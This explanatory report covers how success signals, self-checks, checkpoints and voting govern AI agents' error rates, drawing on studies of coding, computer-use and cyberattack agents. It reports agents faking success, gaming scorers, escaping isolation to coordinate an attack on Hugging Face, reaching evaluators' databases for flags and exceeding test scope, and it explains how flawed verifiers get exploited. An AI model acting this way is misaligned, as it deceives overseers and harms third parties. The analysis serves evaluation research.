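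The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, are old, so the limit of five attempts is weak evidence about current agents. The best number of attempts also varied among these models. For some, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the slow rise. The formula for the ceiling still applies to newer models, which change p, and to better verifiers, which change t and f.

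### How well agents judge their own work

An agent working alone usually has no hidden tests to run, so it writes its own or inspects its work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. For each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and classified the result of the agent's later checks. Luo and colleagues then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests, so that they could compare the agent's judgment of its first solution with the test results.

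The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. On average, they caught 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they caught. They were right 93% of the time when they reported an error, but only 52% of the time when they found none.

The last figure is low because 39% of the wrong solutions passed the check, along with 90% of the right ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by only about 2.3. If the same rates held for a task on which the agent succeeds 1% of the time, only about 2.3% of the solutions it approved would be right. An agent that retries a hard task until it is satisfied would therefore gain very little from its own judgement.

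Self-checking was still useful on tasks of ordinary difficulty. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Agents that repaired more of the errors they caught also solved more tasks. All ten agents used the same surrounding software, which may have encouraged them to check so consistently.

Mistakes that pass such a check are harder to find. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 requests from real software projects, with each request building on the code the agent left after the previous one. The agents submitted their work once they believed it was finished, usually because their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

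In a separate experiment, each model reviewed 2,180 of these submissions, drawn from all ten models, half of them correct and half wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong submissions, while the three stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer's acceptance rates for correct and wrong submissions differed by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 90 for the verifier in the worked example.

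Luo and colleagues' agents did about 50 points better than these reviewers. The tasks and methods differ, but how the solutions were selected probably explains part of the gap. Luo and colleagues tested verdicts on first complete solutions, which include crude errors that show up as soon as the agent runs the code. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers saw only wrong submissions that an agent had already considered finished. Reviewers from other companies' model families did poorly too, so a different model isn't necessarily an independent check.

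A reliable outside signal helped much more, even when it contained almost no information. After a wrong submission, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Depending on the model, agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests by the end of the next request without this message, and 28% to 60% with it. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from the message rather than from a fresh look at the code.

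This is consistent with the theorem-proving experiments, in which models did at least as well by starting over as by studying their failures. The proof checker had already rejected the first proof, so the models tried again either way. A coding agent that judges its work finished won't try again unless something prompts it to.

GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one message saying only that something was wrong. When this message was repeated after every failed repair, for up to eight rounds, they fixed between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once led to about as many fixes as three rounds of the less detailed message.

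### Whether the environment reveals the mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science agents, in which human annotators marked the first step that went wrong. In 69.5% of the runs with a marked mistake, the agent never recovered and the task failed. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake on their own in only about one run in seven.

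In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step was correct when viewed on its own. An agent or observer judging one of these runs by that step alone would see no sign that it had failed.

Recovery depended heavily on the kind of task. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task in 72% of cases. Agents that operated a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software work, a failing test exposes an error that the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. A terminal provides less of this feedback. The tasks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But the result is consistent with Cuadron and Gupta's experiment,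 which changed only the signal.

Training can improve these skills. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a small model's solutions, then trained the small model on the corrections. Across three models, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier with only four billion parameters to locate mistakes. When they used it to choose among several runs of an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

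### Verifiers for agents that use a computer

Many tasks on websites have no test to run, so a language model looks at screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such verifiers with human judgements of 140 runs. WebVoyager and WebJudge already existed, and the paper introduces the third, the Universal Verifier. It draws up a list of criteria from the task before it sees the run, then searches the screenshots for evidence on each criterion. The last column of the table applies the formula for q to an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts.

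| Verifier and underlying model | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected | Accepted runs that are right at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 16% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 38% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 25% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 41% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 88% |

With a newer model, WebVoyager and WebJudge accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected many more successful ones. This is a good tradeoff for an agent that can easily retry, since q more than doubles for WebVoyager and rises from 25% to 41% for WebJudge. The Universal Verifier's advantage comes mostly from its design, since the other two lag well behind it even on the same model.

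The 1% is probably too optimistic, because it amounts to about one run and Rosset and colleagues used the same 140 runs while developing their verifier. On a separate set of 106 runs with outside annotators, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the wrong runs, which lowers q at p = 10% to 49%. WebVoyager with GPT-4o accepted 60%.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. When the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because it showed a problem they had missed.

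### Passing the check without doing the task

If a task is impossible, p is zero and every result the verifier accepts is wrong. As long as f is above zero, an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a wrong result accepted. With f = 5%, this takes 20 attempts on average. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent only has to retry until a result passes.

An agent can also deliberately look for the verifier's mistakes. The value of f depends on the kind of wrong results the verifier sees, although the formula treats it as fixed. A test that catches 99% of accidental errors may catch none of the results that an agent has designed to pass it. Measuring f on accidental errors therefore doesn't show how often the verifier will accept wrong results from an agent that has learned what the verifier checks.

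*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about generating verifiers automatically, cites an extreme case in which an exploit scored 100% on three widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. For such results, f was 100%.

Careful human review can still miss tests that accept wrong solutions. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded 68% of them. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the new collection still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that an AI system that improves itself by keeping whatever scores well will optimise for a flaw in the verifier. In the researchers' own experiments, the verifiers that coding agents wrote erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is usually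 less harmful than accepting wrong ones.

Rahman and colleagues found that agents also faked success in ordinary runs. Some submitted placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to expose them.

Agents did this on a much larger scale in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

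Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and so looked for other ways to satisfy the scorer. Some of the tasks really were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). An agent with such a task could not succeed through more honest attempts, but it might still pass by learning about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents had a general way of cheating within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

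The account of the agents' motives is tentative. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent only six days at OpenAI and had so many records to review that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have.

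## How do checks on intermediate steps change the way errors compound?

The three-dial lock takes 8,000 tries on average if the only signal is the door opening, and 60 if each dial clicks when it is set correctly. Signals at intermediate steps also help an agent that gets most steps of a long task right, and they help more the longer the task is.

Suppose a task has 50 steps. The agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. Assume for now that checks require no extra resources and are always correct.

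With one attempt and no signal, the agent's chance of success is 0.95^50, or 7.7%.

If the agent gets a success signal only at the end, it has to finish all 50 steps to find out whether they were right, and it starts over if they weren't. It needs 13 full runs on average to succeed, or 650 steps.

If the agent can check its work every 10 steps, it saves a checkpoint when a block of 10 is right and returns to the last checkpoint when a block is wrong. Each block is right 60% of the time, so on average a block takes 1.67 tries and the whole task takes 84 steps.

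With a check after every step, the agent never has to repeat more than one step at a time, and needs 53 steps on average.

The gap between these arrangements widens quickly as the task gets longer. The last three columns give the average number of steps the agent carries out before it has a right result:

| Length of the task | Chance of a clean run | Signal only at the end | Check every 10 steps | Check every step |
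|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 7.7% | 650 | 84 | 53 |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 16,900 | 167 | 105 |
| 200 steps | 0.004% | 5.7 million | 334 | 211 |

A task of n steps with per-step success rate p takes n/p^n steps on average, including retries, if the only signal comes at the end. The signal lets the agent retry until it succeeds, so the exponential fall in its chance of success becomes an exponential rise in the number of steps it takes. With a check every m steps, the average is n/p^m, which grows only in proportion to n if m stays fixed.

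The saving depends on both noticing mistakes early and keeping finished work. An agent that notices every mistake immediately but has to start over each time, because it has no checkpoint, still needs about 240 steps for the 50-step task, and that number still grows exponentially with the task's length.

Saving work can also make up for a late signal if the signal shows where the first mistake was. Suppose the agent saves its state after every step, works to the end, learns which step first went wrong, and continues from just before it. It then needs 117 steps on average for the 50-step task and about 1,260 for the 200-step task. If the signal shows only that something went wrong, the 200-step task takes 5.7 million steps on average.

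Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how much a more informative rejection reduces the number of verifier calls in a small program-repair problem with no language model. When the verifier indicated only that a candidate program was wrong, the search needed 1,094 calls on average to find the right one among 2,187. When each rejection also included an input on which the candidate failed, the search could skip every other candidate that gave the wrong output for that input, and needed about 10 calls.

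### What checks cost and how far apart to place them

Real checks take time or money. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how this changes the best arrangement. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let c_v be the price of one check, measured in steps. If the agent makes a perfect check after each of n steps, the average cost is

n(1 + c_v) / (1 − ε),

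because each step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts and the agent pays for a check every time. If a check costs as much as a step, the 50-step task costs 105 instead of 53.

With expensive checks, it is cheaper to make fewer of them and accept that each failure destroys more work. For a perfect check every m steps, the average cost is

(n/m)(m + c_v)(1 − ε)^−m.

The table applies this formula to the 50-step task:

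| Price of one check | Every step | Every 5 steps | Every 10 steps | Every 25 steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 53 | 65 | 84 | 180 | 650 |
| 1 step | 105 | 78 | 92 | 187 | 663 |
| 4 steps | 263 | 116 | 117 | 209 | 702 |
| 16 steps | 895 | 271 | 217 | 296 | 858 |

If one check takes as much work as 16 steps, checking after every step takes more total work than checking once at the end, and both take about four times as much work as checking every 10 steps.

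If each step fails with probability ε and a check takes as much work as c_v steps, the best number of steps between checks, m, is roughly √(c_v/ε). Checking every m steps adds c_v/m to the work per step. A block of m steps fails about mε of the time and then has to be repeated, which adds about mε per step. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, which gives that value of m. Engineers have long used a similar rule, Young's law, to decide how often a conventional computer should save its progress.

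With a 5% error rate, the rule suggests a check about every 4 or 5 steps if a check costs as much as one step. It overshoots when checks are expensive. The exact optimum is

m = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

For a check that costs as much as 16 steps, this gives 11 steps instead of the 18 from the square-root rule.

Spacing out checks helps when each check takes a fixed amount of time, as with a test suite that takes an hour to run whatever has changed. It doesn't help when the time a check takes grows in proportion to the work it covers. A reviewer who has to read every step anyway saves no time by waiting, so checking after every step then takes the least time overall.

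### A test with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested these formulas with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a synthetic 16-step task. In each step, the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another, and kept the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong. At that rate, 45% of unaided chains should end with the right number, and 51 of 100 did.

The researchers then sent the model back to the last checkpoint whenever a block was wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and used earlier data to predict which of the tested spacings between checks would require the least work overall. They predicted spacings of 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, and were right each time. In a final test on 100 new chains, a rule fixed in advance set the spacing at 4 steps. Only one chain failed, and the average work per chain was equivalent to about 25 steps, as predicted.

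The check in these tests was an ordinary program that computed the right number itself by combining the constants of several steps into one calculation, so anyone with such a program wouldn't need the model. The tests confirm the arithmetic of returning to checkpoints, but they don't show how often a real task offers a check this good.

The model's error rate also varied sharply between states of the chain, although the formulas use a single rate. Zhao and colleagues prove that the cost still lies between the values the formula gives for the lowest and highest error rates. If the highest rate is close to 100%, this range is too wide to be useful.

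They also ran a more realistic experiment without a program that knew the answers. They linked 16 math problems into a chain, so that each answer became part of the next problem. When the model solved one problem at a time and a verifier accepted or rejected each answer, it got every answer right in all 70 chains. It did so in 64 chains when it solved the whole chain in one response, and in 65 when it worked step by step without a verifier and with its full history in view. With the verifier, the model saw only the earlier answers it needed, so the shorter input may account for part of the advantage.

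### When the checks make mistakes

When checks are imperfect, the formula for q, the share of accepted results that are right, applies to each step. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the agent's and the verifier's error rates stay the same from step to step, a chain of n accepted steps is entirely right with probability q^n.

The verifier that accepts 95% of right results and 5% of wrong ones was mostly accepting wrong results (84%) when the agent succeeded on only 1% of its attempts. The same verifier works better on the steps of the 50-step task, where 95% of attempts are right, because it has far fewer wrong results to catch. Of the steps it accepts, 99.7% are right, so the chance that the whole chain is right rises from 7.7% to 87%. The agent makes about 55 attempts at steps instead of 50.

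Errors still compound, but more slowly. The verifier lowers the error rate per accepted step from 5% to 0.28%, so the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 250 steps, up from about 14. It would still almost certainly fail at a task of several thousand steps.

Even a weak check can be worth making after each step. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested approved 90% of their right solutions and 39% of their wrong ones. If an agent could check single steps with the same accuracy, its chance of finishing the 50-step task would rise from 7.7% to 32%. Those rates are for complete solutions, though, and may be quite different for single steps.

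If a second check of each step makes mistakes independently of the first, the 87% rises to 99.3%. Longer tasks need more checks per step to keep the overall risk the same, and each extra check rejects some correct steps, so the number of attempts grows slightly faster than the length of the task. For this verifier, it grows roughly as n^1.02.

### Voting instead of checking

An agent can also control errors without a verifier by doing each step several times and keeping the most common answer. This works if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. It is the main counterexample to the claim that a long task requires a success signal.

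Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule under which sampling continues until one answer is d votes ahead of every other. Suppose only two answers are possible, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. The right answer then wins with probability

p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d).

Each vote of the required lead multiplies the odds that the winner is right by p/(1 − p). For the 50-step task, this factor is 19, the same as for one pass by the verifier with a 5% error rate. Requiring a lead of two votes therefore makes the whole chain right 87% of the time, the same as with that verifier, and takes 110 samples on average. A lead of three raises the success rate to 99.3% and takes 167 samples on average.

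Agreement between samples could count as a success signal in a broad sense, since right answers agree more often than wrong ones. But the agent produces this signal by repeating the work and needs nothing from its environment.

Voting has another advantage when actions have lasting effects. The agent can sample many candidate actions before it carries one out, so it doesn't have to undo the rejected ones. A check that only works after the agent acts requires an environment the agent can restore.

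### What voting costs without feedback

Voting needs many more samples when the right answer is only slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Let γ be the difference between their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of samples per step has to grow roughly in proportion to ln(n/δ)/γ², where n is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole task fails. This holds as long as the number of possible wrong answers stays limited.

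In a longer task, each step has to be more reliable. Each extra sample reduces the risk of a wrong vote by a constant factor, so the number of samples per step grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, n. The total number of samples grows as n ln n, which is only a little faster than n. The gap γ has a larger effect, because halving it quadruples the number of samples.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that cleverer ways of counting votes can't avoid this overhead in general. Their proof uses a tree of forks, each with one hidden correct branch. The forks after a wrong turn look just like the others, so the agent never gets a hint that it went wrong. The result covers any strategy that samples only at the current fork and never goes back.

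Suppose a task has 50 such forks and the model picks the right branch 60% of the time. With a perfect check at each fork, the agent needs 83 attempts on average and always succeeds. Without these checks, any strategy of this kind that succeeds 90% of the time needs at least about 1,300 samples on average, and the lead rule needs about 4,000.

Voting usually selects the wrong answer if that answer is more common than the right one, as on the math problems where majority voting stalled. If a wrong answer is ten times as common as the right one and voting continues until one of them leads by three votes, the wrong answer wins about 999 times in 1,000.

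Voting takes many samples when the right answer is rare, even if it is still the most common answer. Suppose it appears in 1% of samples and its only serious rival in 0.5%. The agent needs about 1,400 samples to pick the right answer with 99% confidence, but with a perfect verifier it would find that answer after 100 attempts on average. Voting therefore can't replace a success signal for an agent that usually fails at the step being voted on. It can help an agent that usually fails at the whole task if the task breaks into steps on which the agent usually succeeds.

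The agent also has to vote on each step separately. Correct runs of 50 steps are rare, and two of them may differ in harmless ways, so complete runs seldom match. By the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, voting on complete runs takes about 1,360 steps to reach 99.7% reliability, even on assumptions that favour it, while voting on each step takes 167 steps to reach 99.3%.

### A million steps without a verifier

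Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was already much less capable than the best models of the time. In each call, they gave the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other.

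The system completed the puzzle without error. If the model gets one step in a thousand wrong, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for answers of normal length, a run without voting has less than one chance in 10^455 of finishing correctly. According to the formula, requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

The experiment shows that a small error rate per step does not always make very long tasks impossible, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The model received a working strategy and only had to carry it out. Each position contained all the information needed for the next move, and the answers were short enough to match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues present the result as a test of execution rather than planning.

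During the run, the system also discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format. The error rate rose to about 10% once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens, and badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. Length and format are weak success signals, but they helped with samples that go wrong together, which voting handles badly.

In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two independent samples were never wrong on the same step. Over the full million steps, the first two samples were both wrong more often than chance would explain. This happened less when Meyerson and colleagues discarded overlong or badly formatted answers than when they kept the long ones and repaired the formatting. A few steps remained much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

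Shared errors are the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. If the model prefers a wrong answer on one of 50 steps, voting will almost always choose that answer and the task will fail, even if the other 49 steps are reliable. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models, so the samples are less likely to share a mistake. A check based on outside evidence could reject a wrong answer that wins the vote.

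### Mistakes that surface later

The formulas so far treat a wrong step as fatal unless the agent catches it before moving on. In practice, an agent may keep working after a mistake and later either correct it or do damage it can't undo. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: the agent's work is correct, contaminated by an uncorrected mistake, or irreversibly failed.

At each step, correct work becomes contaminated with probability u. Contaminated work becomes correct again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues set u to 3% and b to 5% as illustrative values, not measurements.

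If the agent never corrects a mistake, its work has about an 11% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps and a 5% chance of being correct at the end. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting contaminated work at each step, these chances rise to 64% and 58%, even though it makes new mistakes just as often.

The probability that the agent corrects a contamination before it causes an irreversible failure is r/(r + b), or five in six in the example. Irreversible failures then occur at a rate of about u × b/(r + b), or 0.5% per step. Errors keep compounding as long as some mistakes can't be undone. At this rate, the agent will probably survive 100 steps, but its chance of surviving 1,000 is only about 1%.

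A mistake that stays in an agent's history can also make later mistakes more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and its accuracy on later steps fell. Wang and colleagues also report that edits by an early GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That drop may partly reflect harder tasks, where failed edits are more common. The experiment doesn't have this problem because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and it supports returning to a clean checkpoint instead of continuing with the mistake in the history.

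Returning to a checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint is correct, and a step can pass its check but later turn out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply that never came. A check on whether each action had worked would have passed both the renaming and the message. Only a check against the purpose of the task, such as whether the message had reached Alex Turner, would have caught the mistake.

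Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the mistake that led to failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the run and became visible only at the end. The median delay was two thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the task failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agents usually responded by trying again or making a new plan, which never fully removed the mistake.

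These figures exaggerate how rarely agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which the agent fully corrected its mistake would usually have succeeded and so been excluded. The annotations also came from a language model. In 52 of the 88 runs, it placed the start of the mistake within one step of where human annotators had marked the decisive step, but Wang and colleagues report no systematic human check of its other judgements.

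The annotations also suggest a limit to checkpoints. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. If the plan is bad, every step can follow it correctly and pass its check while the result is still wrong.

A reliable signal at the end can catch such mistakes, and it works well with imperfect checks along the way. With the 95% and 5% verifier after each step, the agent finishes the 50-step task with a correct result 87% of the time. If it then learns whether the result is right and starts over when it isn't, it eventually succeeds after an average of only 63 steps, not counting the checks. With the final signal alone, it would need an average of 650 steps, and with the step checks alone, 13% of results would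 be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give a general formula for such combinations and show when they take less work than either method alone.

This calculation assumes that the agent can return to a state from before the mistake. If it keeps only its latest checkpoint and that checkpoint already contains the mistake, every retry from there will fail, even with a perfect success signal at the end. Restarting from the beginning avoids this only if the task still allows it and the new attempt doesn't follow the same bad plan.

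## Which harmful tasks show clearly that an attempt worked?

A success signal helps an agent most when it is quick, takes few resources to check, is hard to mistake and is tied to the harm itself. A quick signal leaves time for more attempts, and an easy check adds little to the resources each attempt needs. If the signal is hard to mistake, the false acceptance rate f is close to zero, so even an agent that rarely succeeds can rely on a pass.

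A sign that an attempt worked may not show that it caused harm. An agent can confirm that it has sent 1,000 fraudulent emails, but the harm depends on whether anyone believes them. Unauthorised access, a completed transfer of funds and a running copy of an agent all give clear signals that take little time or effort to check. They differ in how much still has to happen before anyone is harmed.

### Unauthorised access

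An intruder who gets into a computer system usually knows it, because they can see data or run commands that were off limits. Similarly, an attacker who breaks a code can read the message. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that such clear signs of success, which it calls a strong verifier, are typical of cyberattacks. Attackers can also make a lot of money, which pays for many failed attempts.

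An intruder who gains access may still do no damage, because they may have reached an empty test server or the defenders may cut the connection within minutes. Finding a flaw in a program comes even earlier than gaining access. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a benchmark built on real phones, databases and networks, lists several reasons why a flaw may never lead to an attack. The faulty code may not run the way the owner has set up the system, an attacker's input may never reach that code, or the flaw may not lead to anything of value.

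### Capture-the-flag tests

Evaluators often use a capture-the-flag test to show clearly whether an agent has gained access. They hide a unique string, the flag, where the agent should be able to read it only after breaking in. The agent submits the string, and a program checks whether it matches the flag. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so the program almost never passes an agent that hasn't found the flag.

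Wei and colleagues used these tests to measure how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a competition for high-school students. They removed ten that were unsolvable, set aside 54 for development and tested the agent on the other 36. The original agent solved 58% of those 36 on average, with one attempt at each.

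They then tried five ways of improving the agent without outside help:

- making more attempts
- allowing more actions within each attempt
- rewriting the instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- letting the model redesign the steps the agent follows

The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the original agent, to over 81%, with 8 hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The computing cost less than $36.

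The 58% is for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts every exercise that the agent solved at least once in several attempts. If each exercise had a 58% success rate, a second attempt would raise the share solved to 82%. The exercises vary in difficulty, so the agent would need more than two attempts to reach that share, but much of the gain may still come from repeated attempts rather than skill. The gain is still real for an attacker who can reset the target. Where failures leave lasting effects, Wei and colleagues allow the agent only one attempt, which rules out the easiest improvements.

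Rewriting the instructions worked best. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt, added advice to its own instructions and started again. This solved more exercises than the same number of plain repeated attempts. The theorem-proving models in Li and Li's experiments did worse when they saw their failed proofs. Advice drawn from a failure may be more useful than the failed work, but the tasks and models also differed. The test had only 36 exercises, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points.

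Training a model on attempts that a reliable signal identifies as successful can also raise its success rate per attempt. Wei and colleagues collected the 33 successful runs from one round of the development exercises and trained the model on them. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on the test exercises however many attempts it was allowed. After ten passes, its attempts had become too similar, and it solved fewer exercises when it could make many attempts.

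### Are the verifiers perfect?

Wei and colleagues write that "cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers". This is nearly true of the check used in tests that hide a secret string, called a flag, and compare it with the string the agent submits. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it, and outside a test there is usually no flag to find.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, gave agents 898 known software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. OpenAI's agents were taking this evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. An attempt counts as successful only if the agent captures the flag and a second AI agent confirms that it used the assigned flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, captured 226 flags, but only 157 of those attempts counted as successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, with 120 successes.

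Accepting the flag alone as proof that an agent had exploited a particular flaw would have been wrong for 31% of the flags that Mythos Preview captured and 43% of those that GPT-5.5 captured. These captures can still count as successes for an attacker, who only needs some way in.

An agent can sometimes get the flag without breaking into the target. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an agent ran out of ways to attack a website and started exploring its own test environment. A configuration mistake let it reach the evaluators' database, where it found the flag and submitted it.

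A flag also doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its limits. OpenAI describes an evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in July 2026. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, and the instructions named the networks they could attack. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models.

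A real intruder has to decide which files are valuable and whether they are genuine, and some defenders plant decoys. The intruder may still have excellent evidence of having gained access, but has weaker evidence that the access is worth something.

Even a perfect success signal doesn't make a task easy. Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched on standard security defences for the tasks each model had solved, which made the attacks harder but left the flag as clear a sign of success as before. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5.

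In another comparison, a longer time limit helped the stronger model much more than the weaker one. Between the second and sixth hour, Mythos Preview's successes rose from 127 to 204, while the older Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 15 to 16.

### Attacks on websites, with and without a flag

The Wiz and Irregular study shows how cheap retries can be when there is a clear signal of success. In 2025, Irregular and the cloud-security company Wiz built ten test environments, each with a hidden flag and a weakness modelled on a real break-in. An experienced human tester first solved all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine.

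The average cost per success, including failed runs, was below $1 for six of the challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three. These costs cover only running the model, not developing the agent or paying a person to direct it. For seven of the nine challenges, the study lists bounties of $2,000 to $27,500, which companies pay to people who report such weaknesses.

In the three more expensive challenges, the agents found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 per run. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that four or five runs would probably be enough. If runs are independent, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success at the 30% rate and a 99% chance at the 60% rate. An attacker would need nine runs, costing about $18 in total, for a 95% chance at the 30% rate.

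In one of these challenges, the agent succeeded only if its list of guesses happened to contain a particular word. It wrote a new list in each run, so retrying helped. The agents never solved the tenth challenge, which required looking for information outside the target's own systems. They attacked the site directly in every run, and more runs with the same approach would probably have failed too.

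Wiz Research and Irregular also gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges, instead of a single website, and had them choose their own targets. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often failed to follow up promising leads. The flags still marked each success, so the extra cost came from deciding where to look.

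When agents had no clear indication of success, they reported more false findings. They exaggerated minor weaknesses and had trouble telling meaningful access from noise. The study doesn't quantify this effect. The observation is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that agents often approve their own wrong solutions.

A real security incident was harder. Wiz's software had detected suspicious activity on a customer's server. To find out how the attacker had got in, investigators gave an AI agent three starting points from an initial scan. The agent made about 500 tool calls in about an hour and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched the agent then searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes.

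This is only one case, and the agent's starting points may have led it in the wrong direction. A clear signal at the end of a search is of little use to an agent that never gets there. This agent would probably have recognised the right entrance if it had reached it, but it had no sign that it was searching in the wrong place.

### Attacks on whole networks

More recent models can complete much longer attacks. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a series of weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

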